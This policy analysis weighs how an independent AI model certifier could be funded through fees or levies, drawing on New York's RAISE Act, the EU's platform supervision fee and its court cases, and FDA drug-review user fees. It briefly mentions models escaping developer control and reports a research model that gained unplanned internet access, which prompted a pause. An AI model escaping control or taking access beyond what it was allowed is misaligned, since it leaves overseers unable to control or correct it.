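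Some proposals tie examinations to the calendar. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. For eight developers that would mean 24 examinations a year, as in the middle cost estimate, and a certifier could plan its staffing in advance. But a developer could finish a dangerous model the day after an examination and use it for almost four months before the next one. A certifier can avoid this by collecting fees once a year but examining models whenever they are ready.

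### How developers could pay less

A large developer probably wouldn't redesign a product to avoid a $10 million fee, but it decides what to call its models and can often save money by relabeling one.

If the fee is the same for every application, a developer saves money by covering several models in one. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data that Anthropic published in December, lists four Claude models that entered the later stages of training together: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Separate applications for the four would cost $40 million, while one application for the whole family would cost $10 million. The certifier would do about as much work either way, because the models differ in size and ability.

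If updates were exempt from the fee, a developer could avoid paying by describing a much stronger model as a new version of an old one, and the certifier couldn't disprove this from the version number. If the fee applied only to pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer could pay once and then release several increasingly capable models. The later stage, reinforcement learning, gives a model tasks and rewards success, and it can improve a model a great deal without new pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had about the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall capability.

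If the fee depends on the size of a training run, a developer could avoid it by splitting one large run into two, each below the payment threshold, with the second continuing where the first stopped. The certifier could add up all the computing used to produce the finished model, but it would need the developer's records to do so.

A developer would save the most by postponing a release if the fee were due on release, because some of the strongest models never reach customers. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's data include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model, which the company already uses internally, scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. Anthropic had no fee to avoid, so avoiding one can't explain why it kept these models back. But a certifier paid on release would have earned nothing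 from them, even though a model can escape its developer's control or help build a more dangerous successor without going on sale.

Developers also release models in stages. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first and slowing the release of others. A developer could argue that sharing a model with 20 partners wasn't a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a certifier could make internal deployment the trigger instead. It would have to decide when research ends and internal deployment begins, but it would have a reason to examine the model before customers could use it.

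### What happens when developers slow down

Payments tied to activity are least reliable when developers become more cautious, as several did in 2026. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developer intends). No incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. A certifier that charged $10 million at the start of each pretraining run would have lost 5 percent of its 2026 income and would not have known exactly when the money would arrive.

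In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. The company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. If that run had also slipped into 2027, the certifier would have lost another $10 million. Together, the two companies' decisions would have used up a reserve equal to a tenth of the certifier's budget.

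A coordinated slowdown would be much worse. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause by OpenAI and its rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). If every developer put off its runs by six weeks, the certifier would receive two or three fewer payments that year, a loss of about $23 million. A six-month pause would halve the number of runs and cost the certifier $100 million, while doing ten fewer examinations would save it at most $30 million.

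The certifier might also have more work to do during a pause. When Anthropic announced its delay, a reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have moved its computers to later stages anyway. An outside inspector could answer that, but wouldn't be paid for doing so if only new runs triggered fees. The certifier's advice would suffer too, because recommending a six-month halt to training would mean recommending the loss of half its own annual budget.

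Short pauses could have the opposite effect, depending on how the rules define the start of a run. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The interrupted runs had already begun, so under most definitions OpenAI would have owed nothing more when they resumed. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a certifier reviewed that documentation and charged for each continuation as a new start, it would earn another fee from every interruption.

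A levy avoids this because the developer owes the same amount whether it trains or waits. It also suits the oversight Amodei now proposes, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Evaluators would work inside the developer all year, during pauses as well as training, so a certifier that employed them would have no separate examination to bill for.

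### Why computing power is a weak basis

A certifier could try to avoid arguments about what counts as a model by charging for the computing power used in training. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that this was the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve oversight, because it correlates with capability and risk and regulators can quantify it. A certifier could estimate it from a developer's plans and send a bill before the model existed. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26.

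This approach now looks much weaker. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A fee that began at 10^26 would therefore have missed most of a leading developer's models that year. If four of the certifier's 20 models fell below the threshold, it would lose $40 million without having any fewer models to worry about. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong thread, pointed out that the largest Claude models may well be above the threshold. But Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without using more than 10^26 operations in any one run.

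The obvious response is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has proposed 10^25 FLOPs since June and expects the change to affect it more than most rivals because it thinks it trains models more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). David Sacks objects that the lower threshold could burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). His objection is stronger for a fee than for a safety rule, since $10 million per model is trivial for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up.

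A lower threshold would also make income hard to predict. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The high estimate is about three times the low one, so a certifier that charged per model would struggle to plan a budget.

Charging for each operation instead of setting a threshold would create a different problem, because the fee for a given level of capability would fall every year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. Suppose a developer pays $10 million for a run of 10^26 operations. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, the fee for an equally capable model will be $2.5 million after one year and about $600,000 after two, though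 the model will be no safer and no cheaper to examine. Leading developers tend to spend such savings on stronger models, so their bills might not fall much. But a developer a year or two behind would pay very little for abilities that had recently been at the frontier.

The bill would also be hard to check because training figures are secret. Sacks associated leading models with roughly 10^27 operations, days before Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below a tenth of that. Even with full access to the figures, the certifier would have to decide whether to count failed experiments, or the computing that another model used to produce training data.

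Tests of what a model can do would be a better way to decide who is covered. Kaplan's argument about limits on AI development, as 机器之心 summarises it, applies to fees too. A developer can make its pretraining loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for that number. To lower a general capability score, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. The certifier might be tempted to judge more companies' models capable enough to trigger a fee, but it would gain nothing from this if its total budget were fixed in advance and each new payer only reduced the others' bills.

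### The case for charging by activity

Activity fees still have advantages, the first being that they follow the workload. If developers submitted 40 models instead of 20, a certifier funded by a fixed levy would have half as much money to examine each one. It could ask for a larger levy the next year, but the models would need examining before then. A fee for each application would bring in more money as the work increased, though the certifier would still have to hire examiners quickly enough to use it.

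Fees also discourage applications that waste examiners' time. If an examination costs nothing extra, a developer might submit ten versions of a model to see which passes, or send in an unfinished one to learn what the tests contain. Even a fairly small charge would make it choose its submissions more carefully.

The levy is harder to defend when it applies to inactive companies. A developer that has stopped building frontier models can reasonably object to paying for examinations of its rivals' products. But if its old models are still in use, the certifier may have to re-examine them when someone discovers a new way around their safeguards. And if developers stopped owing the levy as soon as they paused training, the certifier would again lose income whenever they became more cautious. A reasonable compromise would be to exempt a company only after it has withdrawn its frontier models and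 a waiting period has passed.

A certifier could get most of these benefits by adding a modest application fee to a levy, much as the US drug regulator combines application fees with annual ones. The fee could be $3 million, roughly the direct cost of an examination. Twenty applications would bring in $60 million, and the levy would supply the other $140 million.

The certifier would lose no money immediately by refusing to certify a model. If the developer submitted two fewer models the next year, the certifier would lose $6 million in fees, or 3 percent of its budget, instead of $20 million. It would also save $2 million in computing, and its examiners could use the time to write new tests. If a six-month pause halved applications, the certifier would lose $30 million in fees and save $10 million in computing. A reserve of 10 percent of its budget would just cover the remaining $20 million.

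## Dividing the bill among the companies

A levy has to raise a fixed total, so whatever one developer avoids paying falls on the others. The basic formula for each developer is:

payment = approved budget × the developer's measure ÷ the total of all developers' measures

The measure can be anything the certifier can count, such as revenue, users or models. In the invented example, developer A has 30 percent of the ten companies' AI revenue, so it pays $60 million if the levy has to raise all $200 million. If application fees brought in $60 million of that, every company's levy would be 30 percent lower.

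Because only shares matter, nobody's bill would change if the certifier overestimated every developer's revenue by 10 percent. If it overestimated only A's by that much, A would pay about $4 million too much and the other nine would save that amount between them. Measuring every company in the same way is therefore more important than measuring each one exactly.

The certifier can adjust the formula with floors, exemptions and caps. A floor is a minimum payment, set so that each company at least covers the cost of dealing with it. A floor of $5 million would raise the bill of J, the smallest developer, from $1 million to that amount. The Chinese developers' combined share would rise from 3.5 to 7.5 percent, but A's would fall only from 30 to 29 percent.

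Exempting companies below a threshold can create a sudden jump in cost for a company that crosses it. Suppose an eleventh developer has revenue just above a $500 million threshold. If all the companies paid equal shares, the newcomer would owe $18 million, or 3.6 percent of its revenue, while a rival just below the threshold would owe nothing. If they paid in proportion to revenue, the newcomer would owe only about $500,000.

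A cap on fees can protect either the developer or the certifier. A cap based on the developer's own profit or revenue spares it a bill it can't afford, and shifts costs towards the richest companies. To keep the certifier from depending on one company, the cap can instead be based on the certifier's budget, with no company paying more than, say, 15 percent of it. This shifts costs towards the smaller companies.

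### New York's levy on frontier developers

New York will start charging frontier developers on 1 January 2027 under its RAISE Act, which reached its final form in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The levy is charged per developer, not per model, so a second model above the computing threshold costs a company nothing extra.

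Under section 1428, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services charges large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for running the office that administers the law. The charge covers all direct and indirect costs, and the section sets no limit on the total or on any company's share. Developers must also file a statement of who owns them and whom to contact, and renew it at least every two years.

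"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the section doesn't define what the shares should be proportional to. In the invented example, J would owe 20 times as much under equal shares as under shares based on AI revenue. Shares based on revenue would also depend on which revenue is counted. The law uses the gross revenue of the whole corporate group to decide who is covered. If the office also used it to divide the bill, Alphabet would owe more than eight times as much as OpenAI, because Alphabet's advertising revenue would count.

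The office could use its general rulemaking power to choose the basis for dividing the bill. Leaving the choice to the office lets it see which companies register before it decides. But a company that dislikes the choice can argue that the legislature never approved it, and a similar argument has already succeeded against the European Union's fee on large platforms.

A developer that fails to file its statement, or to correct false information in it, can owe $1,000 a day, which A earns in about half a second. For late payment, the office can impose "an amount equal to the assessments owed" after a hearing. This could mean that a late payer owes twice the original debt, or only the debt itself. The stronger threat is that a large frontier developer is not allowed to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without paying its share. Few companies would give up New York to save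 on a levy if they believed the office would enforce the ban.

New York's office will mostly handle disclosures and safety incident reports. It won't certify models, so it should cost far less than the certifier, and developers may not think its levy is worth contesting. A larger bill would give them more reason to contest the formula.

### The EU's fee on large platforms

The European Union has more experience charging American and Chinese technology companies under one formula. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, and the European Commission supervises the largest ones itself. *Digital Services Act* (Peers 2026) explains that these are services that 10 percent of the EU's population visit every month. The companies the Commission supervises include Meta, Google and X from the United States, TikTok, AliExpress, Temu and Shein from China, and a few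 from Europe.

OpenAI, a frontier developer, joined them in 2026. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August, and puts its search users in the EU at 159.1 million.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out how the Commission divides its supervision costs. It works roughly as follows.

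1. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the coming year.
2. It gives each service a weight, which is its number of monthly EU users multiplied by the fraction of the current year for which it has been under the strictest rules. A service with 100 million users and a full year has a weight of 100, and one with 50 million users and half a year has a weight of 25. If they were the only two, they would pay 80 and 20 percent of the costs.
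3. It checks each company's bill against a cap of 0.05 percent of the worldwide profit of its whole corporate group in the previous financial year. If the bill is higher, the company pays only the capped amount.
4. It divides the shortfall among the companies still below their caps, again by users and time, and repeats this until nothing is left over.
5. Once it knows what supervision actually cost, it takes any surplus off a later year's bill or adds any deficit to it.

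Companies pay by 31 December for the following year, so the Commission has the money before it spends it. OpenAI should owe almost nothing for 2026. The rules count a service only from four months after the Commission notifies the company, and for ChatGPT those four months end around the end of December.

How much OpenAI pays in 2027 will depend on its profit as well as its number of users. A company that made a worldwide loss has a cap of zero, so it pays nothing however many Europeans use its service, and the profitable companies pay its share. The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 2.3.2023* (2023), the version sent to the Council, defends basing the cap on profit. The cap is meant to keep the fee from significantly affecting a company's viability, and profit is an audited figure that the Commission can compare across companies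 and countries. Using the whole group's profit stops a company from avoiding the fee by putting its platform in a subsidiary that earns nothing. If a company doesn't send in its accounts, the Commission assumes that its fee is below the cap and charges the full amount.

A certifier should not copy the exemption for losses. An AI developer can lose money because it spends heavily on training, and a company that can raise billions for data centres can afford a few million for an examiner. If A made a loss, the certifier would examine A's models for free and depend more on the remaining large payers. B's share of the certifier's budget would rise from 25 to 36 percent, and the concentration index would rise from 0.21 to 0.24.

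The EU's rate would also be far too low. At 0.05 percent, raising $200 million would require the payers to have combined worldwide profits of at least $400 billion, twice the ten invented companies' AI revenue. Groups such as Alphabet and Microsoft have profits from other businesses, but they would then pay most of the bill, and companies that sell only AI would pay little. A cap of perhaps 0.5 percent of revenue would protect a small developer without exempting a large one that was losing money.

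User numbers are also a poor measure for AI, because a developer that kept a dangerous model for internal use would pay almost nothing for it. They may suit the DSA, which is largely about the effects of services that very many people use.

The fee works well as a way of collecting money, though. The European Commission charged €54.8 million in 2025, and every company paid by the deadline, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The Commission spent only €42.6 million of the €58.2 million it had planned for that year, partly because it hired staff later than expected. It will take the €15.7 million surplus off the estimate for 2027. A new AI certifier would probably have the same trouble filling posts, so it would need a similar rule to keep developers from complaining that they had paid for examiners it hadn't hired.

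The fee also makes one company pay a large share of the costs. *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (Brussels Signal, 2025) reports that Meta expected a bill of €11 million for 2024, about 19 percent of the €58.2 million in planned costs. Under the cap, the Commission could charge that much only to a group with at least €22 billion in profit.

### The lawsuits over the EU fee

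Meta and TikTok went to court over their fees for 2023. Companies count their users in different ways, and some had asked for their methods or data to stay confidential. The Commission therefore estimated each company's users with a single method, using data from the outside firms Sensor Tower and Similarweb. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the figures companies report themselves. It also challenged the cap based on group profit and the rule that passes one company's shortfall to the others.

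In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled both companies' fee decisions on a narrow ground. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the judges accepted that the Commission could use one method for everyone and had good reasons to do so, since the formula depends on how the services compare with each other and not on their absolute size. But they objected to the Commission setting out the method in an annex to each company's bill. They held that a method so essential to the fee belonged in a delegated act, a kind of EU rule on which the Commission has to consult national experts and to which the European Parliament and the Council can object. The judges were not persuaded by the Commission's argument that it might have to update such a detailed rule every year.

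The companies didn't get their money back. The court found nothing wrong with their duty to pay, and it kept the annulled fees in force because immediate refunds could leave the Commission unable to supervise the platforms. The fees would stand until the Commission corrected the method, for at most 12 months after the judgments became final. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025) confirms that the same applied to Meta. *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (Tar and Newman, 2025) notes that the court avoided ruling on the platforms' main complaints, including whether the outside data were a fair basis for the bills. The court also didn't rule on the profit cap or the shortfall rule.

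The Commission appealed both judgments, according to MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act* dates the appeal in Meta's case to 20 November 2025. Both appeals were still pending in March 2026, and the 12 months don't begin while they continue. The Commission kept charging fees in the meantime.

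The companies kept suing, and by the end of March the Commission counted 11 open cases over the fee: two about the bills for 2023, three about those for 2024 and six about those for 2025. Google, Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat had joined Meta and TikTok. According to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026), the newer cases again challenge the use of group-wide profits and the way the Commission counts users. The General Court left these questions open, so the companies could still win a ruling that changes how much each company pays.

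This record is fairly encouraging for a certifier. American and Chinese companies have challenged the same fee in the same court for years, and none of them had an overdue payment for 2025 when the Commission reported. The Commission could keep working because the companies had to pay first and dispute the fee afterwards, and because the judges recognized what a refund would do. An international certifier would have no such court above it, so its founders would need to write into the agreement a duty to pay during disputes, the measure, and the method for calculating it. They could let a panel independent of both the certifier and the developers update the method, since a fixed definition of AI revenue might be out of date within a year or two.

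### Comparing the ways to split $200 million

In the invented example, the way the certifier divides the levy makes a large difference to both its largest and smallest payers.

| Rule | A pays | J pays | J's payment as a share of its revenue | Concentration index | Chinese developers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to revenue | $60m (30%) | $1m | 0.1% | 0.21 | 3.5% |
| Equal shares | $20m (10%) | $20m | 2% | 0.10 | 30% |
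| Half equal, half by revenue | $40m (20%) | $10.5m | 1.05% | 0.13 | 17% |
| By revenue, with a 15% cap | $30m (15%) | $2.7m | 0.27% | 0.13 | 9% |

Splitting the bill by revenue matches ability to pay most closely, since every company pays 0.1 percent of its AI revenue, but it also makes the certifier most dependent on its largest payers. Equal shares give the lowest index possible with ten payers, but J pays 2 percent of its revenue while A pays 0.03 percent, so J could reasonably object that equal shares penalize small companies.

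Under the half-and-half rule, each company pays $10 million plus its share by revenue of the other $100 million. The index falls almost as much as it does under equal shares, and no company pays more than 20 percent of the total. J's bill of $10.5 million is still large for a company of its size. Capping each company's payment at 0.5 percent of its revenue would cut J's bill to $5 million, and the larger companies could easily cover the difference.

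The 15 percent cap limits each company to $30 million. A, B and C would each owe more than that, so they pay $30 million each, leaving $110 million for the other seven. D's share of that would be $44 million, so D also pays $30 million. The other six divide the remaining $80 million in proportion to revenue.

The cap and the half-and-half rule give the same index, rounded to two decimals, but put the burden on different companies. The cap charges J much less and mid-sized companies much more. E would pay $26.7 million under the cap, compared with $15 million under the half-and-half rule and $10 million under a plain split by revenue. That is nearly as much as A would pay under the cap, though A earns six times as much. E might well object, but it could hardly argue that a levy of 0.27 percent of its revenue threatened its business.

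The cap looks like the better choice for a certifier worried mainly about its independence, because it limits the largest share directly without overburdening the smallest companies. But once A has reached the cap, it pays nothing more however fast it grows. Companies could also lower their fees by merging, since D and E would pay $57 million apart and $30 million together. And a 15 percent cap needs at least seven payers to cover the full budget. If only the six American developers with more than $5 billion in revenue paid, the certifier could collect no more than $180 million.

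The certifier could avoid the last problem by tying the cap to the number of payers. For example, a cap of one and a half times an equal share would be 15 percent with ten payers and 25 percent with six. The cap would loosen when the certifier had fewer companies to rely on, but the certifier could at least raise its full budget.

No formula can fully satisfy both aims while three companies earn three-quarters of the revenue. If A pays in line with its size, the certifier depends on it, and if A pays less, smaller companies have to pay a higher rate. The only other way to reduce A's share is to raise money outside the industry. Suppose A, B and C paid $30 million each, the other seven paid their ordinary shares by revenue, and governments covered the rest. No developer would supply more than 15 percent of the budget, and J would pay just $1 million. Governments would pay $60 million a year,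 the same amount A would have paid under the plain revenue split. Several governments would share that bill, but they might not pay on time, as the IAEA's unpaid contributions show.

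## Negotiating fees without handing over control of the reviews

A developer that can't avoid a fee may still win concessions in return, such as a one-month limit on examinations. Payers can win such terms whenever the examiner needs their agreement to get its money, or thinks it does, without withholding a payment or threatening anyone. The terms then affect every examination.

American drug review has relied on a bargain of this kind since 1992. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new medicines companies may sell in the United States, and the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) lets it charge those companies for its reviews. Like developers under a sole certifier, drug companies can't choose another examiner for the US market.

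### How the drug fees work

The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the rates for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. A company pays $4,600,753 to apply for approval of a drug that requires clinical data, and half as much for one that doesn't. It also pays $416,857 a year for each approved product, up to five per application. The application fee is due on submission and also covers resubmission after a refusal, so refusing a drug doesn't change how much the FDA collects in application fees.

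The FDA works out how much it needs in total before setting its fee rates, so more products mean a lower rate for everyone. The annual fee of $416,857 per product therefore doesn't reward the agency for approving more of them.

A formula in the law sets the total. According to FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan*, the agency starts with the previous year's base and adjusts it for inflation and expected workload. It then adds money for new staff and projects agreed with industry, and raises or lowers the result to keep a reserve of 10 to 14 weeks' spending. For fiscal 2025, this raised the total from $1.36 billion to $1.48 billion.

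Annual fees are meant to supply 80 percent of the total and application fees 20 percent. This mix keeps income fairly steady. FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows that application fees for 2024 were 25 percent below the estimate, but annual fees were 6 percent above theirs, and the total was almost exactly as planned.

In fiscal 2025, fees covered 77 percent of the FDA's spending on drug review, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion. To keep fees from replacing public money, Congress lets the FDA collect them only if it spends at least as much public money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. That minimum was $288 million in 2025, only 16 percent of the drug-review budget. The rule keeps Congress from withdrawing its money altogether, but it doesn't stop the FDA from becoming more dependent on fees. A certifier's founders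 could instead set the minimum public contribution as a percentage of the budget.

### The five-year bargain

The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates an agreement with the drug industry. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that these agreements set the fees and, in return, "performance goals" for faster and more transparent reviews. Congress makes the final decision.

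The FDA makes its promises in a commitment letter, which tends to grow with each renewal. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VII's Big Commitments* calls this trend "goal inflation" and reports that the letter for 2023 to 2027 had 71 pages. The central promise is to act on 90 percent of applications on time. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* gives the time limit as six months for drugs that get priority and ten months for the rest. For the most novel drugs, that period starts only after a 60-day check that the application is complete. The FDA also has 32 procedural goals, such as answering certain meeting requests within 14 days.

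The law also requires the FDA to consult patients, consumer groups and academic experts (FDA, 2025). But *PDUFA VIII*, the FDA's record of the talks covering 2028 to 2032, lists 57 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, including 12 on finance, and only three with other groups. The number of meetings doesn't prove that the industry got its way, but companies had many more chances to shape the details.

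Companies did win at least one change to the fees. The FDA had proposed charging $10 million when a company first tested a drug in people overseas. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported in April that the industry appeared to have turned this into a discount of about $2 million for testing in the United States. This shows that payers can get fees changed in their favor, though the concession concerned industrial policy and didn't weaken the standard for approval.

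The FDA (2026) confirmed to patient and consumer groups that the talks had ended in May. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) reports that the agency published the proposed letter on 14 August, scheduled a public meeting for 16 September and took comments until 16 October. Congress still has to pass a law by 30 September 2027, or the FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees.

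That deadline puts pressure on the FDA. At the end of fiscal 2025, the agency held enough fee money to last about 11.5 weeks. In 2022, the president signed the renewal on 30 September, the last possible day, and the FDA had to draw on its reserves and plead with companies to pay promptly, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*.

Congress could set any fee, so the industry has no formal veto. But an agency that needs a new law by a fixed date has a strong reason to bring Congress a deal that companies won't oppose.

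Drug companies also suffer when the FDA can't pay its reviewers, because they can't sell a new medicine without approval. In *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, urges Congress to act well before the deadline and warns that a lapse could slow reviews and disrupt drug development.

### Faster reviews and more staff

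Reviews have become much faster under PDUFA. The Chamber says they took more than 29 months on average when the law passed, while the median approval time is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. It also says 70 percent of new medicines used to reach patients abroad first, whereas about 70 percent now win their first approval in the United States. The Chamber advocates for the industry, and comparing an old average with a new median exaggerates the improvement if a few of the old reviews took very long. But KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* also reports that the average fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

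The FDA has also been able to hire more people, and staff time spent on drug review rose from 4,461 staff-years in fiscal 2021 to 5,153 in fiscal 2025. The agency met all ten of its review goals for applications received in fiscal 2024.

BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade association, says the fees don't change any safety standard or force the FDA to take shortcuts. The law supports this, because the goal is to decide on time, and a refusal counts as a decision. The FDA does refuse drugs after taking the money. In fiscal 2024, it approved 76 percent of priority applications and 68 percent of standard ones in the first round of review, according to preliminary figures.

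### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The main evidence of harm concerns the deadlines. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadline with other new drugs. They originally found that 14 percent of the drugs approved near the deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a boxed warning, the most severe warning on an American drug label, compared with 3 percent of the others.

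The FDA disputed the data and couldn't replicate the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected rates of 15 percent for the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent for the 226 others.

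The FDA published its own count for groups of the same size.

| | Approved near the deadline (88 drugs) | All other approvals (226 drugs) | Chance of a gap this large if deadlines made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5 (5.7%) | 6 (2.7%) | About 19% |
| New boxed warning | 10 (11.4%) | 19 (8.4%) | About 40% |

The two sides seem to disagree mainly about the comparison group. Carpenter's 15 percent is about 13 problem drugs among the 88, which fits the FDA's figures because a drug can have both a warning and a withdrawal. But his 5 percent is only about 11 among the other 226, while the FDA found 19 with boxed warnings alone.

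The FDA's count also suggests more problems near the deadline, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. With only 11 withdrawals among 314 drugs, even a real doubling of the risk would be hard to detect, so the count doesn't show that deadlines are harmless.

A later study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) supported the original finding. It found that the FDA's decisions cluster just before deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Carpenter worked on both studies, so the second isn't an independent check.

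Neither study assigned deadlines at random. Reviewers may take longest over the drugs that worry them most, and those drugs might have caused more trouble even without a deadline. But some drugs in the comparison group went through a second round of review, so they weren't all easy cases. The evidence gives good reason to worry about deadlines but doesn't establish how much harm they do.

This evidence also doesn't show that taking companies' money is harmful in itself. PDUFA introduced the fees and the deadlines together, and the studies examined the deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, quoted in Psychiatric Times, argue that relying "more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews just as efficient without the added risk. If they are right, most of the danger came from the deadlines rather than the fees, which provided most of the benefit.

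### A 30-day clock for AI models

Two American plans for AI, the executive order of June 2026 and Hassabis's proposed standards body, allow up to 30 days of access before release. If developers agreed to fund an international certifier, they would probably ask for a similar limit.

Developers would have good reason to care more about the deadline for reviews than the fee. A developer that submitted three models a year at $3 million each would pay $9 million in application fees. Doubling the fee would cost it another $9 million, while delaying one important model by a few weeks could cost it more than $40 million. Developers might therefore accept a higher fee in exchange for a short deadline, and the certifier's finance staff might consider that a good deal.

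The harm from a deadline depends on what happens when the certifier misses it. If the FDA misses a review goal, which no law requires it to meet, the drug stays off the market. Under OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, a developer could release its model if the government's evaluator was late. The studies of drug approvals suggest that even the FDA's softer deadlines may affect decisions. A deadline that automatically allowed release would put much more pressure on examiners and let through models they hadn't finished testing.

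The middle cost estimate shows how quickly this could happen. A full examination takes 15 people ten weeks, or 150 person-weeks. The certifier's 80 or so examiners can work about 300 person-weeks a month, enough for two models. The certifier could therefore meet a 30-day limit in an average month by having 35 people work on each model at once, although adding staff won't speed up some tests. If four models arrive in the same month, it can fully examine two and leave the other two unexamined, or do half an examination of each.

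If developers persuade governments to cut the number of examiners from 80 to 60, the certifier can complete only 18 examinations a year instead of 24, and six models a year reach the market unexamined. The cut has the same effect as approving those six models, even though nobody has lowered the safety standard or approved a bad model.

If a late decision instead kept the model off the market, developers would have a reason to oppose the cut. This rule is harder on careful developers, which would lose sales whenever the certifier was slow. The certifier should have to explain each delay publicly, and the governments that fund it should have to say whether it needs more staff.

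The certifier can also borrow some protections from the FDA. It could start the review period only once it had the complete model, the necessary records and working access, so that a developer couldn't use up the time by answering slowly. The FDA discourages incomplete applications by keeping a quarter of the fee when it refuses to accept one. Its proposed letter for 2028 to 2032 would allow a single three-month extension when an inspection finds problems at a factory. A certifier could likewise extend its deadline if it found a serious fault late in testing.

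Checking whether deadlines were causing bad approvals would take much longer for AI than for drugs. The FDA's 314 drugs weren't enough to settle the question, and a certifier examining 24 models a year would need 13 years to examine as many.

### Other terms developers could ask for

Deadlines are the easiest condition to notice because they are numbers. Developers could also bargain over which models the certifier tests, how it tests them, what it publishes and where its staff spend their time. Many of these requests would be reasonable in a milder form.

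| Term | Reasonable request | Dangerous version |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | An expected date for the decision | The developer may release the model if the certifier is late |
| Test methods | Notice of which risks the tests cover | Advance sight of the tests, or a veto over new ones |
| Scope | A clear rule on which updates need a new examination | An exemption for models that the developer uses only internally |
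| Confidentiality | Protection for trade secrets and model weights | A ban on publishing failures or warning governments |
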